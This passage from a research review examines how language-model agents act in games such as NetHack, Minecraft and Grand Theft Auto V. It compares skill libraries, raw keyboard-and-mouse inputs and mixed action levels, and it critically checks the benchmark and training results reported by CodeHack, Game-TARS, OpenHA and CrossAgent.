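These are selected examples, and Cupiał and colleagues did not count how often such recoveries happen. They also observed that GPT-5 sometimes switched to primitives too late or used them aimlessly.

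They tested the effect of gaps in the skill library more systematically with Gemma-4-31B, removing one family of skills at a time and playing 64 games in each condition. With the full library, the model did about equally well with skills alone (3.21%) and with skills and primitives together (3.16%). When a family was removed, performance generally dropped less if the model also had primitives.

The exploration family mattered most. It includes the skills for using stairs, so an agent limited to skills could barely advance through the dungeon without it. Removing it also caused the largest drop in progress and depth with the mixed interface, even though primitives include commands for walking and taking stairs. Access to the necessary commands evidently doesn't replace a good exploration skill, as the results with primitives alone also suggest.

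### Training with each interface

Up to this point, the models had played without any training on NetHack. Cupiał and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward was the change in the game's score, which for a skill was added up over all the primitive actions it carried out. Both models answered without reasoning first. The table shows their results before training and after 264 updates, averaged over three training runs.

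| | Primitives | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, score | 22 → 203 | 79 → 477 | 178 → 550 |
| Llama, progress | 0.12% → 1.54% | 0.90% → 3.37% | 1.59% → 3.45% |
| Llama, depth | 1.08 → 1.46 | 1.48 → 4.80 | 2.48 → 4.85 |
| Qwen, score | 36 → 335 | 92 → 613 | 216 → 675 |
| Qwen, progress | 0.29% → 1.94% | 0.94% → 3.64% | 1.49% → 4.36% |
| Qwen, depth | 1.17 → 1.54 | 1.81 → 4.97 | 2.45 → 5.51 |

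Cupiał and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the advantage of skills. On average, training gained the two models 0.375 dungeon levels with single actions, 2.7 with skills (7.2 times as much) and 3.2 with both (8.6 times as much). The absolute gap between skills and single actions grew on all three measures.

The relative gap gives a different picture. The next table divides the result with skills by the result with primitives.

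| Skills ÷ primitives | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, score | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama, progress | 13 | 2.2 |
| Llama, depth | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, score | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, progress | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, depth | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Training multiplied the score by about nine with primitives and by about three with skills, so the relative gap between them narrowed considerably on score and progress. Only the ratio of depths between skills and primitives increased, but every game starts on level 1, so a depth of 1.08 means the agent descended only 0.08 levels on average. Measured in levels descended, Llama's ratio fell from about 18 to 8, and Qwen's stayed at about 8.5.

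The safest conclusion is that skills gave both models a large advantage before training, and that this advantage was still large afterwards. Whether it grew depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The training budget also favoured skills in one respect. Each stretch of play used for training contained 16 decisions, whichever interface the model used. If a skill lasts ten primitive actions on average, 16 decisions cover 160 actions instead of 16. The agents with skills therefore experienced more of the game in each update and were probably more likely to see the score change, since 16 steps through an empty corridor may bring no reward.

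Comparing agents after equal numbers of decisions makes sense if model calls are the main expense. The ranking was also the same when Cupiał and colleagues plotted the results against training time. But they did not compare the agents after equal numbers of primitive actions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns more from the same amount of play when it uses skills.

Training nearly removed Llama's disadvantage with the mixed interface. Before training, many of its answers were not valid actions. Afterwards far fewer were invalid, and skills rose from 41% to 78% of its calls in the median game. Across all games, primitives remained at about a third of its calls, so Llama must have relied on them heavily in a minority of games.

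On MiniHack, which Llama had not trained on, the gap narrowed. Llama's average success rate rose from 12% to 25% with primitives and from 57% to 62% with skills. With skills, however, it got worse at the wand-of-death task, possibly because training on NetHack's score had reinforced behavior that didn't suit that task.

Learning from examples worked about as well as reinforcement learning for Llama, but less well for Qwen. Cupiał and colleagues recorded 1,024 games in which Gemma-4-31B used the skills, then fine-tuned the two smaller models on its choices. Fine-tuning alone brought Llama to 3.49% progress, compared with 3.45% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen to 3.41%, compared with 4.36%. Combining the two methods brought Llama to 4.46% and Qwen to 5.25%. A 4-billion-parameter model roughly matched the 4.64% that GPT-5 had reached with the same skills and no training.

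### Stronger play in late 2026

CodeHack's results come from one hand-written skill library and one game, since MiniHack uses NetHack's rules. Cupiał and colleagues improved the skills partly by watching GPT-5 use them, so the library may suit GPT-5 slightly better than other models. Newer models have got much further in the game.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026. To Kenny's knowledge, this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. That is more than seven times the number of steps CodeHack allowed per game.

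Astra wrote its own harness for this. The harness could send several actions at once and had helper functions for tedious tasks, and the agent could consult the game's source code. This resembles a mixed interface in which the model wrote the skills. Kenny had earlier believed that a win would require a carefully handmade harness, but neither wrote nor read any of the code for this one.

Kenny's earlier harness, Glyphbox, was handmade, with functions for finding paths and exploring automatically. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glyphbox's best game in 37 attempts with GPT-5.2 reached 12.6% progress. Both the model and the harness changed between that result and the win, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

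Other results suggest that the model matters a great deal. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra reached 20.6% in the best of five games with BALROG's standard agent, which has no tools and sees only the last 16 observations. GPT-5 averaged 1.78% over 32 games with primitives. A best score isn't comparable with an average, but the difference is very large. Skills tripled progress for models that could hardly leave the first level without them. The gain may be smaller for models that play well with primitives, which Cupiał and colleagues didn't test.

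Fox and colleagues' own agent, PRO-LONG, is a general coding agent with no library of NetHack skills. It can send up to 30 primitive actions per decision, which reduces the number of model calls. The harness records every observation and action in a log, which the agent searches with code it writes as needed. With GPT-5.6, its best first game reached 25.7%.

Fox and colleagues also let each agent play five games in a row with the same seed, the number the program uses to generate the dungeon. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The highest single result was 40.8%. These games show how much an agent can learn from its own deaths, but they are easier in one way than those in CodeHack's experiments, which used a new dungeon every time.

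Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report much more reliable wins in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. Their company, Antithesis, makes software that tests programs by exploring many possible sequences of events. The software now finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. They describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow successes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. But their result measures how quickly a search can find one winning game among many possible ones, while Astra had to keep a single character alive from start to finish.

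## Game-TARS: playing with keyboard and mouse alone

CodeHack's 78 skills work only in NetHack, and Odyssey's `mineDiamond` works only in Minecraft. Each new game needs a new library, and an agent trained to use one library may learn little that carries over to the next. In *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance researchers treat this as a central obstacle to general game agents. Their agent, also called Game-TARS, has no skills written for particular games. It looks at the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

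### One set of inputs for every game

The agent controls the computer with three primitive actions:

- `mouseMove(dx, dy)` moves the mouse a given distance horizontally and vertically.
- `mouseClick(button)` clicks a mouse button.
- `keyPress(keys)` presses one key or several together.

It can also do nothing, or write down some reasoning before it acts.

Each action covers a time slice of 50 to 100 milliseconds. To walk forward for a second, the agent presses W in 10 to 20 slices in a row. Collecting a log in Minecraft takes three seconds, or 30 to 60 slices. A skill like `goto_room` can last one step or fifty, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Game-TARS doesn't need this rule because it stops walking by not pressing W in the next slice.

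This timing makes human play easy to use as training data. A program records the screen, keys and mouse while someone plays, then merges all inputs between two frames into one action. The recording contains no calls to `mineBlock` or `goto_room`, so an agent that uses those skills could learn from it only after someone had identified where each skill began and ended. Keyboard and mouse recordings also have the same format in a racing game, a shooting game and a spreadsheet. The researchers argue that one model can therefore learn from all of them, and that this much larger pool of data outweighs the convenience of special skills.

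The same input can still do different things in different games. W may mean "forward" in one game and nothing in another, and the same mouse movement turns the camera by different amounts depending on the sensitivity setting. During development, the model tended to press Space to jump even when the prompt listed the up arrow as the jump key. The researchers therefore randomly reassigned keys in the training examples and gave the new assignments in the prompt. They also rescaled mouse movements at random, so that the model had to infer the sensitivity from what happened on the screen. Game-TARS still needs a description of each game's controls, but writing one is far less work than writing a skill library.

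### Learning from 20,000 hours of play

The training data included more than 20,000 hours of play. Some players spoke their thoughts aloud, making at least three comments a minute. Speech recognition turned the comments into text, and a language model cleaned up the transcripts. The researchers added general image-and-text data and records of agents that wrote code, did research or operated desktop software. The first stage of training used about 500 billion tokens.

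The recorded inputs lagged slightly behind the picture. If a frame already shows the character turning, a model can learn to infer the action from its result, which doesn't help when it has to choose the action itself. The researchers corrected the delay by comparing the recorded mouse movements with the cursor's position on the screen.

Repetition caused another problem, because more than 90% of the recorded actions were the same as the one before. A model can do well on such data by copying its last action, without learning when to start or stop. The researchers therefore gave the $k$-th identical action in a row a weight of

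$$\omega = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

in training. A key held for 20 slices then has a total weight of just under 2 instead of 20. With this change, the model predicted fewer recorded actions correctly overall (47% instead of 59%), but its accuracy when the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

Game-TARS also had to learn when to reason. In one Minecraft comparison, it succeeded in 55% of tasks without reasoning and 45% when it reasoned at every step, partly because it sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal. Its success rate was highest, at 63%, when it reasoned only at important moments. This used an average of 37 tokens per step, compared with 68 when it reasoned at every step.

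### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

The main Minecraft test used more than 800 tasks with written instructions. The training data included plenty of Minecraft, but not these starting worlds. The table compares two versions of Game-TARS with the best earlier agent in each category. The first version started from an open 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on game data. The second started from ByteDance's own model, which uses 2.5 billion parameters at a time, and was trained on all the data.

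| Minecraft tasks | Best earlier agent | Game-TARS, games only | Game-TARS, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 42.1% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| Crafting and other menus | 36.7% | 39.1% | 55.4% |
| Combat | 31.9% | 38.1% | 66.1% |

The paper's main claim is that Game-TARS roughly doubled the previous best success rate. Its success rate is 1.5 to 2.1 times that of the best earlier agent in each table row. The games-only version is a fairer comparison with other open models, and its lead is only 2 to 8 percentage points.

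The researchers also tested the full version in games it had not seen. In four browser games, its best score in five runs was close to or better than the best score from a group of at least four people new to the games. It beat the group's best score in a jumping game and a flying game. It also outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all the maps tested from the shooting game Doom. These are encouraging signs of generalization, but the browser games paused while the model computed its next action. People don't normally get such pauses, which help most in games that depend on quick reactions.

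### The action set or the data?

Game-TARS differs from earlier agents in both its actions and its training data. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also trained Minecraft agents that act on targets they locate on the screen, as many desktop software agents do. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, the agent with raw keyboard and mouse inputs did worse than the one with on-screen targets. With more game data, it approached the other agent's best result.

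Switching to raw inputs therefore brought no gain by itself. The large gains came from the pooled data. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Minecraft success from 42% to 65%, and adding the image-and-text data and other agent records raised it to 72%.

This supports the claim that an agent with universal inputs can benefit from other games. It doesn't show that universal inputs are necessary, because the researchers didn't train an agent that uses on-screen targets on the same pool of games. They argue that converting the recordings would take a lot of work and that such actions transfer poorly between games. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. They also didn't add 200 billion tokens of Minecraft alone, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of quantity.

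*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the action set more directly. Five models played 34 browser games both by specifying raw keyboard and mouse inputs and by choosing named actions such as `move_forward()`, which the harness translated into fixed inputs. By my calculation from the paper's results, average progress was 34.8% with raw inputs and 35.0% with named actions.

 

The names made almost no difference because each still stood for a single action, and the game paused during every decision. CodeHack's skills, each of which could replace dozens of steps, helped much more.

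### Other agents trained across games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent also works from the screen, without access to the game's internal state, and acts through 96 keys and a mouse. Its developers trained a small Gemini model on human play, added examples of reasoning and dialogue, and then used reinforcement learning (*SIMA 2*, 2025). In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human players. SIMA 1's figures come from the same new and harder tests (Google DeepMind, 2025).

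SIMA 1 already used a keyboard and mouse, so the doubling must come from the better model and training. The comparison with humans slightly favors the agent, because people had the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and lost time to inattention and technical delays. Even so, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called real-time play from the screen alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

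*NitroGen* (2026) takes the pooling idea further by training on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. Software extracted the players' actions from the videos. In unseen games, the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) points out that NitroGen outputs gamepad commands. Pooling seems to require an action format that many games share, but it doesn't have to be keyboard and mouse.

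### VistaWise: skills built on the mouse and keyboard

An agent can also keep its skills and give up only the game's programming interface. In *VistaWise* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the agent plays Minecraft with skills that send ordinary mouse and keyboard inputs to the desktop game.

| Skill | What the model must supply |
|---|---|
| `turn(x, y)` | Distance in pixels between the crosshair and the target |
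| `mine_log(d)` | How long to hold the mouse button |
| `craft_iron_pickaxe(i_x, i_y, s_x, s_y)` | Screen positions of the iron ingots and sticks |

These skills do less than Voyager's. Unlike `mineBlock`, `mine_log` works only if the character is already facing a tree within reach. GPT-4o has to choose the skills and fill in the numbers.

It gets the positions from an object detector, a small vision model that marks trees, ores and inventory items on the screen. Fu and colleagues trained the detector on 471 labelled frames. The harness uses a tree's apparent size to estimate whether it is close enough. The agent also receives relevant facts from a database of Minecraft recipes and tools. GPT-4o mini wrote the skill functions from a few handmade templates, and fewer than half of the functions needed minor corrections.

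VistaWise obtained a diamond in 33% of 15 runs, compared with 25% for the best earlier agent without a game interface and 15% for the network that Baker and colleagues trained. With so few runs, the lead over 25% is about one diamond. The earlier figures also come from other papers, and Fu and colleagues turned off lava lakes in their world, which may have made mining safer.

The cost savings are more impressive. Fu and colleagues estimate that 160 iterations cost $1.28, compared with about $25 for Voyager, although part of the difference is due to GPT-4o's lower price. They also avoided the huge datasets used to train the other screen-based agents.

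The saving depends on knowledge about Minecraft that people built into the system. When Fu and colleagues removed the detector and had GPT-4o look at the screen directly, it made a crafting table in all three attempts but never a wooden pickaxe. VistaWise removes the need for a programming interface, but most of the work of adapting to a game remains, because a new game would need a new detector, new facts and new skills.

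### Current models at the controls

General models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent ones on 150 tasks based on missions from Grand Theft Auto V, a game of driving, flying and shooting in a large city. They rebuilt 103 of the tasks in a separate 3D environment and based the other 47, which involve aiming a gun, on still images.

The model sees screenshots and replies with keys, durations and mouse movements. For example, this action turns the view left while the character runs forward for 0.6 seconds:

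```json
{"keys": [{"key": "w", "duration_seconds": 0.6},
          {"key": "Shift", "duration_seconds": 0.6}],
 "mouse": {"move": {"dx": -80, "dy": 0}}}
```

Unlike Game-TARS, the model must set in advance how long to hold each key, up to a second by default, so each reply is a very short case of call-and-return control. The 3D environment pauses while the model generates each reply.

The best result was 70.9%, by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 89.8% for three experienced human players. The table shows how much results varied by type of task.

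| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3-Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Following a moving target | 94% | 56% | 100% |
| Driving to a destination | 72% | 23% | 90% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41% | 0% | 82% |
| Escaping pursuers | 25% | 13% | 81% |
| Flying and landing | 8% | 0% | 46% |
| All 150 tasks | 70.9% | 41.8% | 89.8% |

The models had the most trouble when they had to keep adjusting to movement. Weaker models sometimes detected a turn on the map but began steering too late or held the key too long. GPT models brought aircraft to the runway but corrected a fast descent too late to avoid a crash.

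Chen and colleagues identified the first relevant mistake in each of 565 attempts. In 63% of them, the model had misjudged an input's direction, size or duration, or had failed to adjust it as the situation changed. GPT-6 Astra recovered within ten decisions about two-thirds of the time, while the four models from outside OpenAI did so less than 26% of the time.

Training can improve such control, but the gains may not extend to every kind of movement. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 50 generated walking tasks. Its success rate rose from 54% to 73% at walking and from 15% to 23% on 100 tasks in the real game. Its driving score stayed at 3%, even though walking and driving use the same keys.

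### The price of short actions

Chen and colleagues also varied the maximum length of a key press and tested letting the game run while the model decided what to do. They ran these tests with GPT-6.1 Sol on the 103 tasks in the 3D environment.

| Longest key press | Game pauses for decisions | Success | Decisions per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Yes | 66.3% | 121 | 11.2 million |
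| 1 second | Yes | 62.1% | 63 | 4.3 million |
| 2 seconds | Yes | 60.5% | 43 | 2.5 million |
| 1 second | No | 39.8% | 32 | 1.8 million |

Shorter actions let the model correct itself more often, but the gain was small and required much more input. Halving the maximum action length from one second to half a second raised success by about 4 percentage points and multiplied input tokens by 2.6. Input grows faster than the number of decisions because the model rereads a longer history at each decision. With a two-second limit, the model could still have chosen short presses, but two-thirds of its actions lasted more than a second, so it evidently had trouble judging when it needed finer control.

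Slow decisions lowered success far more. When the game didn't pause for the model, about 14 seconds of game time passed per decision, although the key presses lasted less than a second. Success at following, stopping and escaping other characters fell to zero. It stayed at 100% for walking and indoor tasks, because a destination doesn't move while the model is choosing an action.

One way to reduce the delay is to let a smaller, faster model handle the controls. *TaskFrame* (2026) pairs a planner for whole tasks with a controller that predicts keys and camera movements frame by frame. This returns to SayCan's split between a planner and learned skills, but without a fixed list of skill names. *Player-1* (2026) instead lets a single model use longer key presses and combined inputs. The model used more combined inputs as reinforcement learning went on, so even an agent trained on raw controls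 can benefit from slightly larger actions.

Agents can also become more general by writing programs. In October 2026, Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* reported that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had beaten the Ender Dragon. They were general coding agents with no scripts prepared for Minecraft, and they wrote 2,783 programs during the 27-hour game instead of relying only on ordinary controls. A model that can write its own skills this readily weakens the objection that every game needs a handmade library. But its programs still need a way to control the game. Many commercial games don't provide one, so the screen, keyboard and mouse may be the only interface available.

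## OpenHA and CrossAgent: models trained to act at several levels

An agent that plays through the keyboard and mouse can still choose larger actions, as long as a low-level controller turns them into key presses. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of action in Minecraft and found that none worked best everywhere, so they trained one model to use several. (This is Zihao Wang of Peking University, not the Wang who led the work on Voyager.) CrossAgent (December 2025) learned to choose among three kinds of action at every step.

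### Five kinds of action

| Kind of action | Example | What turns it into key presses |
|---|---|---|
| Text key presses | `move(dx='4.0', dy='-1.0') and keyDown(keys=(keyboard.left.control, keyboard.w))` | Simple code that reads the text |
| Motion command | "Go forward, turn left" | A controller for movements |
| Screen-position action | `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])` | A controller that acts on a place in the picture |
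| Language skill | "Chop down trees" | A controller that follows written instructions |
| Learned code | One of 15,000 codes | A decoder trained together with the codes |

The text example is a primitive action. The model moves the mouse slightly while holding Control and W, which makes the character sprint, and then processes the next image.

A motion command describes a movement without naming an object. A screen-position action names an object and gives its position in the image, so the controller can mine whatever is there without recognising it. A language skill is harder to carry out because the controller must recognise and locate the object itself, such as a tree.

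The learned codes come from recorded play. During training, an encoder network compresses a short stretch of it into a list of numbers. The system replaces this list with the closest entry in a fixed table, and a decoder network learns to reproduce the original actions from that entry. The language model then learns to output the entry's code as if it were another word. The design comes from *OmniJARVIS* (2024), an earlier Minecraft agent. With this design, people don't have to invent a list of skills, but a person watching the agent can't tell what a given code is meant to do.

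### The same model and the same recordings

All five agents started from a version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, that had been trained further on questions and captions about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues took their examples of play from the recordings that Baker and colleagues had released. These contain only pictures and inputs, so a program used rules to label the larger actions. For example, it adds the label "sprint forward" when the player holds down the keys for running, and "turn left" when the player makes a series of mouse movements to the left.

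Game-TARS describes such labelling as too laborious across many games. Within one game, rules can do the labelling automatically, but the model also learns any mistakes the rules make.

The agents with larger actions trained on equal numbers of action tokens, so they are fairly comparable with each other. The comparison with the model that writes key presses as text is less even, because it processed 3.59 billion tokens in training, while the agents with motion commands, screen positions or language skills processed 1.58 billion.

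The benchmark is the set of more than 800 tasks used for Game-TARS's Minecraft scores. The researchers designed and checked the tasks by hand. "Embodied" tasks involve moving and handling objects in the 3D world, and the rest involve menus or combat. The agent sees only the screen and attempts each task at least three times, in new worlds. Agents that almost always failed averaged just under 400 steps per task, which suggests a limit of about 400 steps, or 20 seconds of play. The benchmark therefore tests control over short tasks, not long chains of prerequisites like those for making an iron pickaxe.

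Older agents did poorly on embodied tasks. The network that Baker and colleagues trained succeeded in 6.0% of attempts, and STEVE-1, a successor that follows short written instructions, succeeded in 8.0%. Wang and colleagues say the scores were low because earlier work trained and tested agents on a narrow set of tasks. The table shows the success rates of their own five agents.

| Kind of action | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
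|---|---|---|---|
| Text key presses | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Motion commands | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Screen-position actions | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Language skills | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Learned codes | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

### Why no kind wins everywhere

Screen-position actions did best on embodied tasks and in combat, but text key presses did much better on menus. Results varied even more between individual tasks. With motion commands, the agent killed a sheep almost every time, although its average success rate in combat was 4.3%. With language skills, it chopped down trees in 95% of attempts, compared with an average success rate of 11.3% on embodied tasks.

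Part of the explanation is that each kind of action can express different things. A screen position can identify a target precisely, but only if the target is in view. Otherwise the agent has to use a general "explore" action, whereas a motion command could turn it left. Motion commands, however, can't specify which of two sheep to hit. Menus require exact cursor movements, and the text model controls the cursor directly.

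But the scores also depend on the controllers. In the published code, CraftJarvis' *OpenHA*, the screen-position agent works with ROCKET-1, a small network trained on Minecraft play, and SAM2, a model that outlines objects in pictures. An earlier agent that used ROCKET-1 scored 18.9% on embodied tasks, 27.9% in combat and zero on menu tasks. With the new model choosing ROCKET-1's targets, the scores were 37.1%, 26.5% and 6.7%. ROCKET-1 probably limited the combat and menu scores.

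Another experiment in the paper supports this. When a model named a screen position and then moved the mouse itself, it succeeded at 35.1% of menu tasks instead of 6.7%. With motion commands, the success rate was 29.5% instead of zero. That model had also practised ordinary key presses, so the controller is not the only difference. Still, a model that produces phrases like "cursor move right and up" can evidently use a menu. The table is best read as ranking action types together with the controllers that carried them out.

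### Chain of Action

In an ordinary two-level agent, the language model chooses a high-level action $A$ and a separate controller chooses the key presses. Wang and colleagues had one model write both, a method they call Chain of Action. Let $i$ be the instruction, $o$ the picture on the screen and $a$ the primitive action. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(A, a \mid i, o) = P(A \mid i, o)\; P(a \mid i, o, A).$$

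The first factor is the probability that the model writes the high-level action $A$. The second is the probability that it then writes the primitive action $a$, with its own $A$ already in front of it. Training raises the product for the pairs in the recordings. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(A, a \mid i, o) = \log P(A \mid i, o) + \log P(a \mid i, o, A).$$

The model can therefore learn both parts together by predicting the next token, as language models normally do.

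In an invented example, the instruction is to chop a tree, with an oak on the left and a birch on the right. The model writes "attack the oak" with probability 0.8 and "attack the birch" with probability 0.2. It turns left with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Its overall probability of turning left is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

Once the model has written down the oak as its target, the probability of the key press rises to 0.9. Stating a target makes the key press more certain, which helps if the target is right but hurts if it is wrong.

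The equation holds for any model and doesn't imply better play, since a model could learn the 0.74 directly. The hope is that the additional labels teach the model what each key press was for, and that writing $A$ gives it more computation before it acts. A person can also read the stated target, though the key press may not follow from it.

Training had two stages. The model first learned high-level and primitive actions separately, then learned to write them in sequence. The second stage used less than a tenth of the training tokens.

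Robotics researchers have tried something similar. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) uses a sequence of rough movements as the intermediate step, and argues that this carries more of the detail needed for precise control than a sub-task described in words or an image of the goal.

### Speed and success

A model trained this way can work in two modes. In the fast mode, it writes only $A$ and leaves the next several steps to the controller. In the slow mode, it writes both $A$ and $a$ at every step. With screen-position actions, the fast mode processed 5.61 frames per second and the slow mode 1.22. A minute of play at Minecraft's normal speed would therefore take about 3.6 minutes in the fast mode and more than 16 in the slow one.

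Most of the delay comes from calling the large model for every primitive action. The text model, which generates no high-level actions, ran at only 1.36 frames per second. Generating a screen position before each action added less than a tenth of a second per step. In the slow mode, high-level actions therefore still guide the model but no longer reduce the number of calls to it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the slow mode is consistently more successful, but in their comparison it scores lower on embodied tasks for both kinds of action. The scores themselves are also questionable, because nearly all of those listed for the slow models match the results of the combined model described below, not those of models trained on a single kind of high-level action. The next table uses the single-kind results from elsewhere in the paper.

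| | Embodied | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Motion commands, separate controller | 27.4% | 4.3% |
| Motion commands, Chain of Action | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Screen positions, separate controller | 37.1% | 26.5% |
| Screen positions, Chain of Action | 24.9% | 14.8% |
| Text key presses only | 27.0% | 10.0% |

On these figures, Chain of Action improved results with motion commands but worsened them with screen positions, probably because ROCKET-1 was already good at hitting a given target and the language model was a poor replacement for it. Compared with plain text key presses, writing a high-level action first helped in combat with both kinds of high-level action, but on embodied tasks only with motion commands.

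*DeepHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later extended the chain to more levels, from skills described in words down to motor controls. A longer chain gives the model more text to process at each step, so *DeepHA* compresses the history. This shortens the model's input by about 75% without lowering performance.

### One model for three formats

Wang and colleagues next trained a single model, also called OpenHA, on text key presses, motion commands and screen-position actions together. They left out language skills and learned codes. Because each chain ends in a primitive action, the model can learn that "approach the sheep" and "go forward" may both require pressing W.

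The user, not the model, chooses the format by setting it in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the model's input. This let the researchers compare the combined model with a specialist in each format. In the table, the specialist's score comes first and the combined model's second.

| Format | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 27.0% → 27.5% | 25.8% → 32.5% | 10.0% → 31.9% |
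| Motion command, then key press | 31.2% → 24.8% | no score → 29.5% | 15.8% → 25.6% |
| Screen position, then key press | 24.9% → 30.1% | no score → 35.1% | 14.8% → 29.8% |

The combined model did better in all but one comparison, with about the same total training (3.6 billion tokens) as each specialist. The exception was motion commands on embodied tasks, where it scored more than 6 percentage points lower. On embodied tasks, none of its formats reached the 37.1% that screen-position actions achieved with ROCKET-1 as the controller.

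The combined model fought best when it wrote only key presses, with no high-level action before them. The mixed training data must therefore have improved its combat in some way other than by giving it an intermediate step to write. Practice at locating sheep and monsters on the screen may have improved its aim even when it didn't state a position. On menus, writing the screen position first raised success slightly, from 32.5% to 35.1%.

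### How CrossAgent learns to choose

A fixed action format is inconvenient in a task with several phases. For example, motion commands suit searching for a sheep but are too vague for hitting it. CrossAgent starts from the OpenHA model and is trained specifically to use a mixed interface. At each step, it chooses a motion command, a screen-position action or raw mouse and keyboard input.

Training begins with recorded examples in all three formats, so that the model can produce each of them. A short phase of reinforcement learning on single steps then prepares it to choose between them. The researchers use the results of this phase to relabel the examples, then train the model on them again. In the last and longest phase, the model plays 30 Minecraft tasks, ten each from mining, combat and crafting. This phase lasts more than 80 rounds, each with over 6,400 interactions with the game.

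Both phases of reinforcement learning use GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. In the last phase, attempt $j$ receives one reward $r_j$ for the whole episode. GRPO converts it into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every reply in the successful attempt more likely, including the model's choice of level at each step, and every reply in the failed attempts less likely.

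If successful attempts tend to use motion commands while the character is searching, the model learns to do the same, without being given a rule that these commands are good for walking. The method is imprecise, because a poor choice in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a good one, and these errors average out only over many attempts. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

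The conference version, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as balancing task rewards against the amount of reasoning used. The model should use the more laborious kinds of action only where they improve its chances of success.

### From searching to striking

In one published episode, the task is to kill a sheep. Four of CrossAgent's outputs, slightly simplified, show it changing level:

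1. `Motion: move forward`. The character walks ahead.
2. `Grounding: Approach sheep (780, 661)`. The agent has a sheep in view and gives its position. The picture is only 640 pixels wide, so the coordinates must be on a relative scale. If that scale runs to 1,000, the sheep is to the right of the centre and below it.
3. `Action: move(0, 0) and press() and click(left)`. The agent leaves the mouse and keyboard alone and clicks the left button, which strikes the sheep.
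4. `Motion: no_op`. The agent does nothing for a step.

A similar pattern appeared across 20 episodes. CrossAgent mostly used motion commands to look around, mixed all three kinds while it approached, and relied on screen positions and raw actions to attack. Trees don't move, so CrossAgent could walk towards them with motion commands and needed less tracking.

CrossAgent followed a different order when crafting an enchanting table. It began with raw actions to open the recipe book and filter the list, because these steps are the same every time. It then used screen positions to find the right icon and motion commands to move the cursor towards it.

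### What the choice of level adds

The fairest comparison is with agents that were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but could use only one kind of action. The first column shows success on the 30 training tasks, and the others show it on new tasks.

| Agent after reinforcement learning | Training tasks | New: embodied | New: menus | New: combat | New: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
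| Raw actions | 70.1% | 28.9% | 69.8% | 28.4% | 42.4% |
| Screen-position actions | 52.6% | 27.2% | 57.2% | 33.9% | 39.4% |
| Motion commands | 61.9% | 41.5% | 49.0% | 26.8% | 39.1% |
| CrossAgent | 68.8% | 40.0% | 78.8% | 28.4% | 49.1% |
| CrossAgent without the single-step phase | 54.5% | 39.0% | 58.0% | 22.2% | 39.7% |

On new tasks, CrossAgent's average was almost 7 percentage points higher than that of the best agent limited to one kind of action. It was clearly the best at menus and nearly the best at embodied tasks. In combat, it did no better than the agent using raw actions and worse than the one using screen positions. On the training tasks, the agent using raw actions did slightly better than CrossAgent.

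Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the improvement over OpenHA, whose scores were around 30%. The agent with motion commands succeeded at 49% of menu tasks, up from zero in the original comparison.

CrossAgent's combat score is uncertain because the researchers also report 45.1% in their main comparison, which raises the overall average to 54.6%. The embodied and menu scores are the same in both places, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

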